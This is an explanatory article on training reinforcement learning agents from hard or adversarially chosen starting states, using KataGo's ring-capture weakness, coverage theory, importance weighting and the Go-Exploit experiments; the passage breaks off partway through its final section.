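# Training reinforcement learning agents on adversarially generated starting states: when it helps and when it does not

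## What it means to train on hard starting states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying them out and collecting rewards. In training on hard starting states, some practice runs begin partway through the task, in a situation that a person or an algorithm chose because the program handles it badly or because an opponent would try to bring it about. Researchers have used this technique in board games, video games and robot control. They do this because a program that always starts at the beginning can go through millions of practice runs and hardly ever reach the situations in which it fails.

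*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent picks an action based on the environment's current state, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. The agent doesn't know this value, so it learns an approximation, called the value estimate. An episode is one run from a first state to an end. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) notes that board games fit this scheme well. The state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward is the final result, commonly +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

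### A Go program and a ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of points, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group that loses its last liberty comes off the board.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, whose design the strongest Go programs follow. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the position's value. Before every move, the program uses this network to run a tree search. Each step of the search follows a path through the tree of possible continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When the search reaches a new position,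 the network estimates its value, and the program uses that estimate to update the average values of the moves that led there. The search ends with new move probabilities, which are usually better than the network's own.

The program then plays whole games this way against itself, which is called self-play (some versions also use earlier copies of the program as opponents). After each game, training nudges the network's value estimates towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards those that the search produced. David Wu, who wrote the open-source Go program KataGo, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that this loop keeps improving the program because the network plays better with search than without it. The network therefore always has a stronger player to imitate, and each improvement in the network makes the next search stronger.

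The weak point is that the network learns from the positions that turn up in its own games and has to extrapolate to all the rest. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, note that AlphaZero begins every self-play game from the opening position and, for only the first few turns, picks moves at random in proportion to how often the search visited them. After that it plays the most visited move. The search includes some added noise, but late positions still get much less exploration than early ones, and late positions that neither side would head for get almost none.

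A large group of stones that forms a ring is one such position. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu guessed that large rings whose safety is still in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He also suggested a possible cause of KataGo's errors in these positions. KataGo's network was convolutional, so information travelled across the board only from neighbour to neighbour. An easy way for such a network to count liberties is to add up the counts passed along from each stone's neighbours. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, but in a ring the counts can keep circulating, so the same liberties get counted several times.

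A correct algorithm would be harder to learn and would help in less than one game in a thousand, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn it. Convolutional networks now seem less likely to be part of the cause, because Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found the same weakness in a Go program built on a different type of network. The scarcity of rings in the training data remains a plausible cause.

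The fault is rare, but it matters because opponents can look for it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that lures KataGo into forming a ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

### Changing where episodes begin

Let ρ0 stand for the distribution of ordinary starts, meaning the states in which real games or tasks begin. In Go this is essentially one position, the empty board. In a card game it covers all the possible deals. Let h stand for a distribution of hard starts, for instance a collection of Go positions with a ring already on the board. Training on hard starts draws the first state of each episode from the mixture

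q = (1 − β) ρ0 + β h

where β, the injection share, is a number between 0 and 1. In practice the program tosses a weighted coin before every episode. With probability β it loads a position from the collection, and otherwise it sets up an ordinary game.

Changing the starting state leaves the game's rules, the reward and the learning algorithm unchanged. Stones in a ring position have the same liberties, captures work the same way, and the winner still gets +1. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with other letters and also leaves the game's dynamics (the rule that leads from a state and the players' actions to the next state) unchanged. It draws its injected states uniformly from records of competent play, without selecting for difficulty. Mathematically, these varied starts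 differ from hard starts only in the choice of h.

The mixture carries over to what training optimises. Write J0 for the agent's expected reward from ordinary starts and Jh for its expected reward from hard ones. Averaging over the coin toss gives

Jq = (1 − β) J0 + β Jh.

Usually the goal is to raise J0, and training on Jh is a means to that end. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026), which studies a deck-building video game, defines its objective as the win rate from ρ0 and calls an update from a restarted episode a heuristic step towards it. The paper evaluates only on complete runs from ordinary starts. This matters because a win rate over the training mixture would change if β changed or easier positions were swapped in, even if the agent stayed the same.

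The injection share β is a fraction of episodes, not positions, and episodes that begin mid-game are shorter. If a full game lasts 250 moves, a game from a ring position lasts 100, and β is 0.001, then hard-start games supply about 0.04% of the positions the program plays through, rather than 0.1%.

To correct its misjudgment of the ring, the program loads a position that it values at 99% for the player who owns the ring, then plays both sides. If the capture is close enough for the search to find, the owner loses, and training lowers the estimate for that position. Over many such games, the network should learn to recognise the danger earlier, and the search in ordinary games, which uses the same network, should begin to avoid it. But both sides share the same wrong estimate, so if the game starts too many moves before the capture, the attacking side may never try it, and the result would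 then reinforce the error.

Hard starts can come from several sources, each with its own limitation. People can write them by hand, as KataGo's developer and its users did with ring positions, but a hand-made collection covers only weaknesses that somebody already knows about. Starts can also come from the agent's own failures. Chen and Xie store situations their agent has reached and restart more often from the kinds of situation in which full runs end in defeat. This needs no expert, but it would have done little for KataGo, whose ordinary games hardly ever contain a ring. An adversary's games can supply such missing situations because they show where an opponent would take the agent, but they may cover only that opponent's habits. A learned generator can also create starts or whole tasks. *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling* (Laux, Arenz and colleagues, 2020)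 cites work by Held and colleagues, who trained a neural network to produce increasingly difficult tasks for an agent. Without constraints, a generator may produce tasks that are impossible to solve.

### Other kinds of adversarial training

Researchers use the term "adversarial training" for several interventions that do not change the starting state, and results for one do not necessarily apply to another.

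An adversary can disturb what the agent observes while leaving the true state unchanged, as if somebody showed the Go program a board with one stone missing. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) applies this to wind farms. One controller did very well on clean readings, but under four of the adversaries the farm's output fell nearly to that of a farm that does not steer its turbines. Practice against such errors trains an agent to rely less on its inputs. The Go program's failure with the ring is different, because the program receives the correct board and misjudges the position.

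The disturbance can also affect the agent's actions or the physics of its environment. Laux and colleagues describe a method by Pinto and colleagues in which an adversary adds harmful noise to a robot's actions at every time step, so that the robot learns to cope with small errors in the simulator's physics. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of the available actions from agents that learned games such as simplified poker through self-play. These agents did not recover even with extended training. In Go, this would mean forbidding the program certain moves, which changes the game itself, whereas an agent given a hard start plays on from a bad position under the normal rules.

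The most similar method is training against an adversary from ordinary starting states. Only the opponent is unusual, while the rules, observations and first state stay normal. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Tseng and colleagues used such opponents for one of their defences, in which the program played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. They judged that this was less sample-efficient than starting from hand-picked positions, but was easier to scale and required no Go expertise. In each game against the adversary, the adversary has to build the trap again from an empty board before the program can learn anything about rings. However, the program also practises the moves that lead up to the trap, including the ones that would have avoided it.

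Some methods are borderline cases. Laux and colleagues wanted a robot arm to practise separating two entangled objects from awkward positions, but they could reset the real arm to only a few positions. So they let an adversary control the arm for a fixed number of steps and rewarded it for reaching states where the agent's own value estimate was low. The agent then took over without interference. It therefore faced a hard starting state, even though an adversary had produced it.

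Having an adversary drive the arm into hard states also has an advantage over composing them by hand, because the resulting states are certainly reachable. Artificial positions may not be. Wang and colleagues criticised an attack by Lan and colleagues that added two moves to a Go board, because the move history then implied that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move. A hand-made hard start can have the same defect if its recorded history is one that the program would never produce.

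### Three outcomes to measure

In Scientific American, Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Any assessment of training on hard starting states has to consider average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it also has to distinguish attackers developed before the defence from those developed after it.

- **Ordinary performance** is the win rate or reward from ordinary starts against ordinary opponents.
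- **Fixed-attack robustness** is performance against an attack that existed before anyone trained the defence.
- **Fresh-attack robustness** is performance against an attacker that somebody trained, or trained further, against the defended agent.

Fresh-attack robustness is closest to exploitability, a standard notion from game theory that Lanier and colleagues define as the average gain a worst-case opponent can obtain against a policy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, exploitability is zero exactly when the players' policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly for small games, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for an exact calculation, so the best they can do is train an attacker and see how well it performs.

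As Wang and colleagues note, the result is a lower bound on how vulnerable the program is. An attacker that wins proves that the program has a weakness, but one that fails may only have needed more training. A claim that a program is robust to new attacks therefore means little without the amount of computation the attacker used. Tseng and colleagues report how much computation each of their attacks took compared with the program it beat.

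The three can differ, as a hypothetical Go program illustrates. It wins 50% of its games against an equally strong rival and 3% against an opponent that builds rings. Its developers collect positions from that opponent's games and start one in a thousand training games from them. After this training, the program wins 98% of its games against the same opponent, so its fixed-attack robustness has greatly improved.

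The agent's win rate in ordinary games is still 50%. If rings decide fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand, fixing the weakness completely would raise that rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The developers could not detect that gain in a match of 10,000 games, where the standard error is about half a point.

Then somebody trains the old opponent further against the repaired program. The opponent learns to build a larger ring around a different kind of inner group, and the program again wins only 3% of games. This is plausible because ring positions vary in many ways. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer listed some of them: the size of the ring, the kind of eye it has (an eye is an enclosed empty space that helps a group survive), whether the group inside is alive or dead, how many liberties each group has, and whether there is another ring inside the first. These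 features can combine in many ways, and an attacker needs only one combination that the training positions did not include.

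## What theory predicts when the starting distribution changes

Starting some training episodes from new states changes how much experience the agent gets of each state, and it can also change which policy the training favours. Most of the theory concerns the first effect, which researchers discuss as coverage.

### Coverage and the mismatch coefficient

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that trains from starting states chosen by its designer, called a restart distribution, but is judged on its performance from the ordinary ones. In one example, the agent must reach a goal at the far end of a corridor of 50 states. In each state, two actions lead back and one leads forward. An agent that picks actions at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal, and until then it has no evidence that any action is better than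 another. If some episodes begin right next to the goal, a third of those episodes reach it on the first step with random actions. The agent can then learn the last step, then the one before it, and so on.

Training can also make a state rare. Another of their examples has only two states, and learning to do better in one makes the agent stay there. The share of time it spends in the other state falls from 0.2 to as little as 10^−7, even though it still has the most to learn there, and its average reward stays flat for a very long time.

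Their main result needs some notation. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1, and a reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The agent therefore looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps if γ is 0.99. Let d\*(s) be the share of its time that an optimal policy spends in state s when it begins from ordinary starts, with later steps discounted in the same way. Let q(s) be the probability that a training episode begins in s. The mismatch coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

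M = max over s of d\*(s) / q(s).

If the optimal policy spends 2% of its time in some state and 0.1% of training episodes begin there, M is at least 20. If no training episode begins there, M is infinite.

The last ingredient is the improvement that training has left undone. For each state, take the most the agent could gain by changing its next action and then carrying on as before. Average this over the states that the agent visits in training, and let ε be an upper limit on the average. Then

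J0(π\*) − J0(π) ≤ M ε / (1 − γ)².

The left side is the gap in ordinary performance between the optimal policy π\* and the agent's policy π. (Kakade and Langford scale rewards so that a policy's value lies between 0 and the largest possible single reward.)

The proof starts with the gap in performance, which is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average gain still available in the states that the optimal policy visits, because small mistakes add up over an episode. But ε bounds the average over the states that the agent visits in training, so the proof multiplies ε by the largest ratio of the optimal policy's visiting frequency to the agent's. The remaining factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from replacing the agent's visiting frequency in that ratio with the frequency of starting in each state. An episode spends at least a share 1 − γ of its discounted time in its first state, so a state's share of training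 visits is at least 1 − γ times its share of starts.

The bound holds for any policy, whatever algorithm produced it. It covers a Go program as long as the opponent is fixed, because a fixed opponent is part of the environment. But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and M = 10, an ε of 0.00001 permits a gap of 1, which is the whole range if rewards lie between 0 and 1. In Go, M is infinite for any realistic collection of starts, since training never begins from most of the positions a perfect player would pass through. The version of the bound that uses visits instead of starts is more useful in Go, because games that begin from the empty board also visit later positions.

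Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, showed how the mismatch coefficient affects the length of training. A policy gradient method repeatedly nudges the policy in the direction that most increases expected reward. In their simplest case, the method comes within δ of the best possible ordinary performance after

T > 64 γ |S| |A| M² / ((1 − γ)^6 δ²)

updates. Here |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Because M enters as a square, halving the mismatch cuts the guaranteed training time to a quarter. Halving the tolerated shortfall δ quadruples it, and doubling the number of steps that the agent looks ahead multiplies it by about 64.

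The guarantee relies on strong assumptions. The policy is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so nothing learned in one state carries over to another, and each update uses the exact gradient rather than an estimate from sampled episodes. The guarantee applies only to the best policy found during the run, which may not be the last. Go has so many positions that the number of updates in the formula is meaningless. AlphaZero-style programs also don't use this algorithm, but the reason M appears in the formula still applies to them.

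A small gradient can mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it almost never reaches the states where it could improve. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the second case occurs in a corridor of H + 2 states when the agent picks the right action less than a quarter of the time. With H = 1,000, the gradient is below 10^−119, while the policy's value is about 125 below the optimum on a scale that runs to 1,001. This difficulty is specific to methods that follow the gradient. Algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states can solve the corridor in reasonable time.

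Some methods seem to avoid the problem. The natural policy gradient rescales each update so that the frequency of visits to a state cancels out, and Agarwal and colleagues show that it needs at most 2/((1 − γ)² δ) updates, whatever M is. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) notes the same for trust-region methods, which limit how far each update can move the policy. But both results require the agent to know exactly how good each action is in every reachable state, and a real agent has to visit those states to find out. When Agarwal and colleagues replace the table with a policy that has limited parameters, the mismatch coefficient reappears in one of their bounds, where it multiplies the approximation error, which extra data cannot remove.

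### Eight hundred visits instead of one

Suppose a program plays a million training games, and a critical position arises naturally once per million games on average. There is a 37% chance that the program never sees it. Suppose also that the injection share β is 0.0008, which Tseng and colleagues report as the share of KataGo's self-play games that, from December 2022, began from hand-written ring positions. About 800 games, or 0.08% of the total, then begin from hard positions instead of ordinary ones. If all of them begin from the critical position, the program sees it about 800 more times.

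The program gains much more than it loses. With 800 games from the position, it can estimate its chance of winning there with a standard error below 2 percentage points, whereas it can learn almost nothing about that chance from a single game. Losing 0.08% of the ordinary games raises the standard error of its estimates from those games by only 0.04%.

The same trade-off appears in the visit-based version of Kakade and Langford's bound. During training, a share 1 − β of a policy's visits comes from ordinary starts and a share β from hard ones. For a given policy, adding hard starts can therefore raise the ratio of optimal visits to training visits in any state by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β), or 1.0008, while lowering it at the critical position by a factor of about 800.

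In real collections, each position gets fewer games. With 800 different positions, each gets one game, and the benefit depends on how well the network generalises between positions.

More visits to a state in training also may not produce more wins in ordinary games. If the agent and a perfect player both reach the critical position once in a million games, turning a certain loss there into a certain win adds one win per million games. Hard starts can noticeably raise ordinary performance only if good play reaches the state much more often than the agent currently does. This is true in the corridor, where the best policy always reaches the goal and the random one almost never does.

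A newer result concerns the speed of learning. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the mismatch that arises because common implementations give late steps of an episode as much weight as early ones, although the discounted objective gives them less. This mismatch is unrelated to starting states. The paper proves that training still converges to the optimum for policies stored as tables. Late in training, the remaining shortfall is proportional to the sum, over all states, of each state's frequency under the objective divided by its frequency in training.

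Without any mismatch, every term equals 1, so a rare state eventually contributes as much to the shortfall as a common one. If the formula also holds for hard starts, seeding should help considerably. With one common state and one that makes up a millionth of visits, the sum is 2 without seeding and about 1.002 when seeding raises the rare state's share to 0.0008, which cuts the shortfall by about half. However, the formula applies only late in training, and a program that has seen the rare state once is far from that stage.

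### Which states matter when there is an opponent

In the bounds above, a state counts only if the optimal policy visits it. If a good player would always avoid some position, its d\* is zero and the theory gives no reason to practise it. This is an argument against many hard starts only if the opponent is fixed, because a real opponent chooses half the moves and can lead the game into positions where d\* is zero.

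Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, asked what a fixed set of game records must contain for a learner to find an equilibrium from it. The records must cover equilibrium play by both sides and everything that can happen when either player deviates while the other sticks to the equilibrium, whereas records of optimal play are enough in the single-agent version of the problem. They call this condition unilateral concentration and prove that no weaker condition is enough, even in games where the players take turns.

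The proof uses a small two-player game played on a table of numbers. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, which together select a number that the first player wants to be high and the second wants to be low.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The records cover every cell except bottom left. If that cell holds 0, the equilibrium is top left, and if it holds 1, the equilibrium is bottom right. The records include both of these cells, but more data on the three known cells would not help determine which one is the equilibrium. Whatever strategies the learner chooses, in at least one of the two games the players could gain a total of 0.25 or more by switching to their best responses.

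An unfinished ring on a Go board fits this description, because the attacker has made moves that no perfect player would make, while the program may not have made a mistake yet. Game theory therefore supports training from positions that self-play avoids. The standard is demanding, because training has to cover every possible deviation, not just those of one known attacker.

Even this may be too little for a program like KataGo. Cui and Du's algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it assigns low values to moves on which it has little data, so it can avoid a mistake without any data on what follows. KataGo's network instead overrated its chances in unfamiliar ring positions, so it probably also needs training on the positions that follow its own mistakes.

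### Whether the best policy changes

In principle, extra training from hard states shouldn't teach a Go agent a worse way to play ordinary games. Both players see the whole position, and the best move depends only on that position, not on the moves that led to it (where a rule forbids repeating earlier positions, the relevant history counts as part of the position).

One can therefore work backwards from finished games, where the rules determine the winner. One move before the end, the player to move picks whichever move leads to the best result, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier move, back to the empty board. This gives a best move in every position, including those that no sensible player would reach. The resulting policy is optimal from the empty board, from a ring position and from any mixture of the two. Agarwal and colleagues credit the single-agent version of this result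 to Bellman and Dreyfus. For Go, Tseng and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and worst-case accuracy. The argument doesn't apply to games with hidden cards, where the best action depends on what the other player probably holds and a changed start can bias that judgment.

A policy can be optimal from ordinary starting states, such as an empty board, and still play badly in positions that its own good moves keep it from reaching. Adding hard starting states requires it to play well in those positions too, and a sufficiently flexible policy can do so without playing any worse from the ordinary ones.

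Real networks are not that flexible. Kakade and Langford warned that if the agent can choose only from a restricted class of policies, the policy that does best from the restart distribution may do badly from ordinary starts. Suppose a network cannot tell an ordinary state from a hard one, so it must take the same action in both. Action A is right in the ordinary state and action B in the hard one. The table shows the rewards.

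| | Ordinary state | Hard state |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0 | −1 |
| Action B | −0.1 | 0 |

Every ordinary episode leads to the ordinary state and every injected episode begins in the hard one. On average, the agent loses β × 1 per episode if it always chooses A and (1 − β) × 0.1 if it always chooses B. B is better when β > 0.1 (1 − β), or when β is above 1/11 (about 9.1%). The hard starts change the best choice from A to B only above that share, and the agent then loses 0.1 in every ordinary episode. At β = 0.0008, A is much better, with an average loss of 0.0008 per episode compared with almost 0.1 for B.

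The threshold is lower if the ordinary state is uncommon. If it arises in only 1% of ordinary games, B loses 0.001 (1 − β) and the choice flips at a β of about 0.1%. But then the loss from the flip is only 0.001 per ordinary game.

This reflects a general limit. The policy that is best for the mixture must do at least as well on the mixture as the policy that is best for ordinary starts. Writing this out with Jq = (1 − β) J0 + β Jh and rearranging gives

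loss in J0 ≤ β / (1 − β) × gain in Jh.

A win rate can't rise by more than 100 percentage points, so at β = 0.0008 the ordinary win rate can fall by at most about 0.08 points. At β = 0.18 the limit is 22 points. The same algebra applies when the extra games are played against an adversary instead of from hard starts. Tseng and colleagues, who gave 18% of training games to an adversary, wrote that they were more willing than KataGo's developer to sacrifice some average strength. The limit assumes that training finds the best policy the network can represent for its mixture of games. If training stops early or the network forgets what it learned, the win rate can fall further.

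*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) gives a further reason not to rely on coverage alone. It studies agents that can start from a distribution that covers the state space well but must choose from a limited class of policies. A classical algorithm succeeds with a manageable number of episodes if the class is closed under improvement, meaning that for any policy in the class, the class also contains one that takes the best action in every state, assuming the agent follows the original policy afterwards. Without such a condition, no algorithm can succeed efficiently in general, however good the coverage. Kakade and Langford's algorithm can fail even when the class contains an optimal policy.

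The difficulty is that an agent improves in stages, and its best action now depends on what it will do later. If its network cannot represent the intermediate policies, errors at later steps make it misjudge earlier ones.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also show that a good starting distribution has to be supplied, not just exist, because no method that only searches over policies is guaranteed to compensate efficiently for its absence. They also show that when a huge number of possible observations come from a small number of underlying situations, an agent can learn efficiently if it has covering starts and can return to any state it has already visited. This gives some theoretical support for combining a supplied collection of hard positions with restarts from the agent's own games.

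### Weighting hard starts back to ordinary play

Importance weighting lets an agent practise hard states more often without changing the objective. It weights each piece of experience by its frequency in ordinary play divided by its frequency in training. Seeding makes the critical Go position turn up about 800 times as often, so each visit gets a weight of about 1/800, and 800 visits together count as much as one natural visit. Averaging over 800 outcomes instead of relying on one cuts the variance of this part of the program's estimate by a factor of about 800.

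The weights have to compare how often each state is visited. Ordinary Go games never begin with a ring on the board, so comparing starting states instead would give every injected game a weight of zero.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) develops this weighting for accidents that happen regardless of what the agent does. If an accident has true probability p and the simulator produces it with probability p′, a step with an accident gets the weight p/p′ and any other step gets (1 − p)/(1 − p′). They showed that p′ should equal the share of the total value that comes from accidents. An accident that happens in 1% of steps but accounts for half the total value should therefore occur in half the simulated steps.

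Frank and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, where a broken link could cut off traffic and incur large penalties. The algorithm raised the daily probability of a failure from 0.9% to 15.5%, and its estimate of the network's value settled much faster than a standard method's. On small random problems with an accident probability of 0.001, the standard method did worse even with 2,300 times as much experience. But Frank and colleagues only estimated the value of fixed policies, and their method needs the true accident probability as an input.

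Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, extended the idea to agents that are still learning. Their method adjusts the policy and the frequency of rare events together, choosing the frequency that makes the policy's updates least noisy. They tested it on a version of mountain car, a standard task in which a car must drive back and forth to get up a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifts, which changes when the car should reverse, and all penalties are 1,000 times larger.

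An ordinary policy gradient method learned the normal episodes but made almost no progress overall. Ciosek and Whiteson's program raised the share of rare episodes to about 80% and did far better, although it learned the normal episodes more slowly. This share is close to what Frank and colleagues' rule would suggest, since the rare episodes account for about 91% of the expected penalty if the car drives equally well in both landscapes.

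In another version, the agent could not tell which landscape it was in, much like the two indistinguishable states above. About 90% of the episodes the program chose were rare. This method was slower than the ordinary one on normal episodes at first but soon caught up, because the landscapes were similar enough for practice in one to help in the other. Confusing two states therefore hurts ordinary performance only to the extent that they need different actions, and it can help where they need the same one.

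The main danger of importance weighting is high variance. If 99% of training episodes begin from hard starts, each ordinary episode gets a weight of 100, and a few lucky or unlucky ones can dominate an update. The variance is much worse when each step has its own weight, because the weights multiply. A weight of 1.1 per move grows to about 20 billion over 250 moves. Kakade and Langford rejected importance weighting for their corridor because of this variance.

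A more basic objection also applies in games. A weight of 1/800 makes the program treat the critical position as occurring once in a million games, which is correct against ordinary opponents but badly wrong against one who can bring it about every time.

### Average-case and worst-case objectives

J0 is an average-case objective. It weights each situation by how often it arises in ordinary play, so a mistake that matters once in a million games costs almost nothing. A worst-case objective scores a policy by its result against whichever opponent does best against it:

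maximise over policies π the minimum over opponents ν of J0(π, ν).

The games still begin from ordinary starts, but the opponent can steer them anywhere the rules allow. If the opponent can force a position, it can arise in every game, however rarely it arises naturally.

Training on hard starts from a fixed collection lies between the two. It weights dangerous positions more heavily than ordinary play does, but it still optimises an average. Suppose the collection contains 100 equally common kinds of ring position, and the program always wins from 99 of them and always loses from the last. It wins 99% of its games from the collection, but an attacker who can force the last kind wins every game. Training would get closer to the worst-case objective if the collection kept shifting towards the positions the program currently handles worst.

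The starting positions where an agent scores lowest include those that are lost whatever it does, and practising these can't improve its result. Some methods therefore look for positions with the largest regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the agent's, rather than the lowest score.

Outside of games like Go, worst-case training often lowers average performance. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to do well under the worst physics within a certain distance of the standard simulator. With a small distance, the robots did well in the standard simulator but coped badly with disturbances, while with a large one they became too cautious or their training became unstable. Starting with a small distance and enlarging it as the robot improved raised average rewards under disturbances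 by 24.1%.

Such a robot has to use one policy for many versions of the physics, often without being able to tell which version it is in. Like the network with two indistinguishable states, it performs worse in the good case when it learns to be cautious for the bad one. A Go program can see from the board whether there is a ring, so any similar loss in performance must come from limits of its network or its training.

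### Predictions for experiments

Changing the starting states should improve ordinary performance when good play often passes through states that the agent rarely reaches. If this explains a gain, starting from states recorded in strong players' games should help more than starting from states that strong players would avoid, and the gain should shrink once the agent explores well by itself. Kakade and Langford suggested in 2002 that restart states be chosen using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go.

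If a weakness almost never matters in ordinary games and only a small share of training games start from injected states, ordinary performance should stay the same while robustness to fixed attacks improves a lot. If the ordinary win rate still rises by several points, repairing the weakness can't fully explain the gain, and the varied practice has probably improved the program's play more generally.

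Hard starts might also leave both measures unchanged. This should happen if the network does not distinguish the hard states from ordinary ones and β is below the threshold at which the best action flips. Raising β past that threshold would then improve performance on the hard states but worsen it on the ordinary ones. A larger network, or an extra input that distinguishes the two kinds of state, should allow the improvement without the loss.

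Ordinary performance should fall only if β is fairly large or training goes wrong. If a program gives 0.08% of its games to hard starts and its ordinary win rate drops by two percentage points, the loss is about 25 times the limit of β/(1 − β). The likely causes are unfinished training or forgetting, and longer training should recover some of the loss. The limit only rules out large losses at small shares, so it doesn't determine which share works best in practice.

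The theory predicts very little about robustness to new attacks. The bounds with exact formulas treat every state separately, so they give no guarantee for a position that training never reached. Any protection against new attacks has to come from the network's ability to generalise. An experimenter can measure this by leaving one family of positions out of the collection, such as all rings above a certain size, and testing the program on that family. If the program still loses from those positions, a new attacker could target them.

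## Starting self-play from positions throughout the game

Part of any benefit from hard starting positions may come from beginning games in a wider range of positions, whether or not they are difficult. Experiments with varied starts show how large that part could be, and the most thorough is by Trudeau and Bowling. Their method, Go-Exploit, changes where AlphaZero's self-play games begin and almost nothing else.

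### How Go-Exploit picks a starting position

Go-Exploit keeps an archive of positions, which at first contains only the opening position. Each self-play game starts from the opening position with probability λ, and otherwise from an archive entry chosen uniformly at random. The injection share β is therefore 1 − λ.

From there the game proceeds as in AlphaZero, and its first few moves are still random even if it begins from a late position. The archive can hold many copies of the same position, so positions that come up often in play are also the most common starting positions.

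The method has four versions. Two of them store positions from self-play games, one in an expanding archive that keeps every position and the other in a circular archive of fixed size, where each new position replaces the oldest. In 9x9 Go, the circular archive held a million positions, enough for roughly the last 244 of the run's 900 training steps.

The other two versions store positions that the search visited, whether or not they occurred in the game. Separate processes collect these positions by playing full games from the ordinary start. A search visits hundreds of positions per move, which is too many to keep, so one version uses a circular archive and the other keeps a random sample from the whole run.

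Trudeau and Bowling tried λ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25 in 9x9 Go, and all four versions of their method did best with 0.1. In Connect Four, where they also tried 0, the best value was 0.1 for the two versions that store played positions, 0.01 for the circular archive of search positions and 0 for the random sample. Even with λ at 0.25, about 75% of games started from the archive, and at the best settings 90% to 100% did. They did not test small injection shares like the 0.08% that KataGo gave to ring positions.

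### Faster learning and a higher final level

A change to training can help a program reach a given strength sooner, or it can raise the strength at which the program stops improving. Averaging results over a training run makes these effects easy to confuse. Suppose two programs' win rates rise steadily from 0% to 80% and then stay there, but one takes 300 training steps and the other takes 800. Over a run of 900 steps, their average win rates are 67% and 44%, although the finished programs are equally good.

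Trudeau and Bowling used this kind of average as their main measure because they wanted to measure how much a program learns from a given amount of data. They ran each method 30 times in Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, and 30 times in Go on a 9x9 board. The program took a training step after every 4,096 new positions it produced, so the methods had equal numbers of positions but different numbers of games. Each Go run used about 3.7 million positions. The reference opponent was MCTS-Solver, a tree-search program without a neural network. It played at four levels, ranging from the same number of search steps per move as the trained programs to 1,000 times as many.

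In 9x9 Go, all four versions of Go-Exploit improved much faster than AlphaZero, but the final win rates against MCTS-Solver were similar. The table gives Go-Exploit's win rate in direct play against AlphaZero after training, with each figure based on 1,800 games.

| Positions in the archive | Connect Four, step 300 | Connect Four, step 600 | 9x9 Go, step 300 | 9x9 Go, step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
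| Played, all kept | 53.8% | 64.3% | 79.0% | 64.1% |
| Played, most recent | 48.3% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Searched, random sample | 51.3% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| Searched, most recent | 58.2% | 63.2% | 75.3% | 65.2% |

Go-Exploit's lead over AlphaZero in Go shrank with training, from about 230 points to about 110 on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into rating differences. Go-Exploit was still clearly ahead when the runs ended, but they were too short to show whether AlphaZero would have caught up.

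In Connect Four, Go-Exploit's lead over AlphaZero grew instead, and AlphaZero levelled off at a lower win rate against MCTS-Solver. This gap in final win rate may be due to tuning. Trudeau and Bowling chose settings by average win rate. They report that AlphaZero could reach the same final win rate with other settings, but so slowly that its average was worse.

### Positions that the search considers but play never reaches

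Starting games from positions that nobody has played is useful because the program chooses a move by averaging the network's estimates for the positions that could follow it, including unplayed ones.

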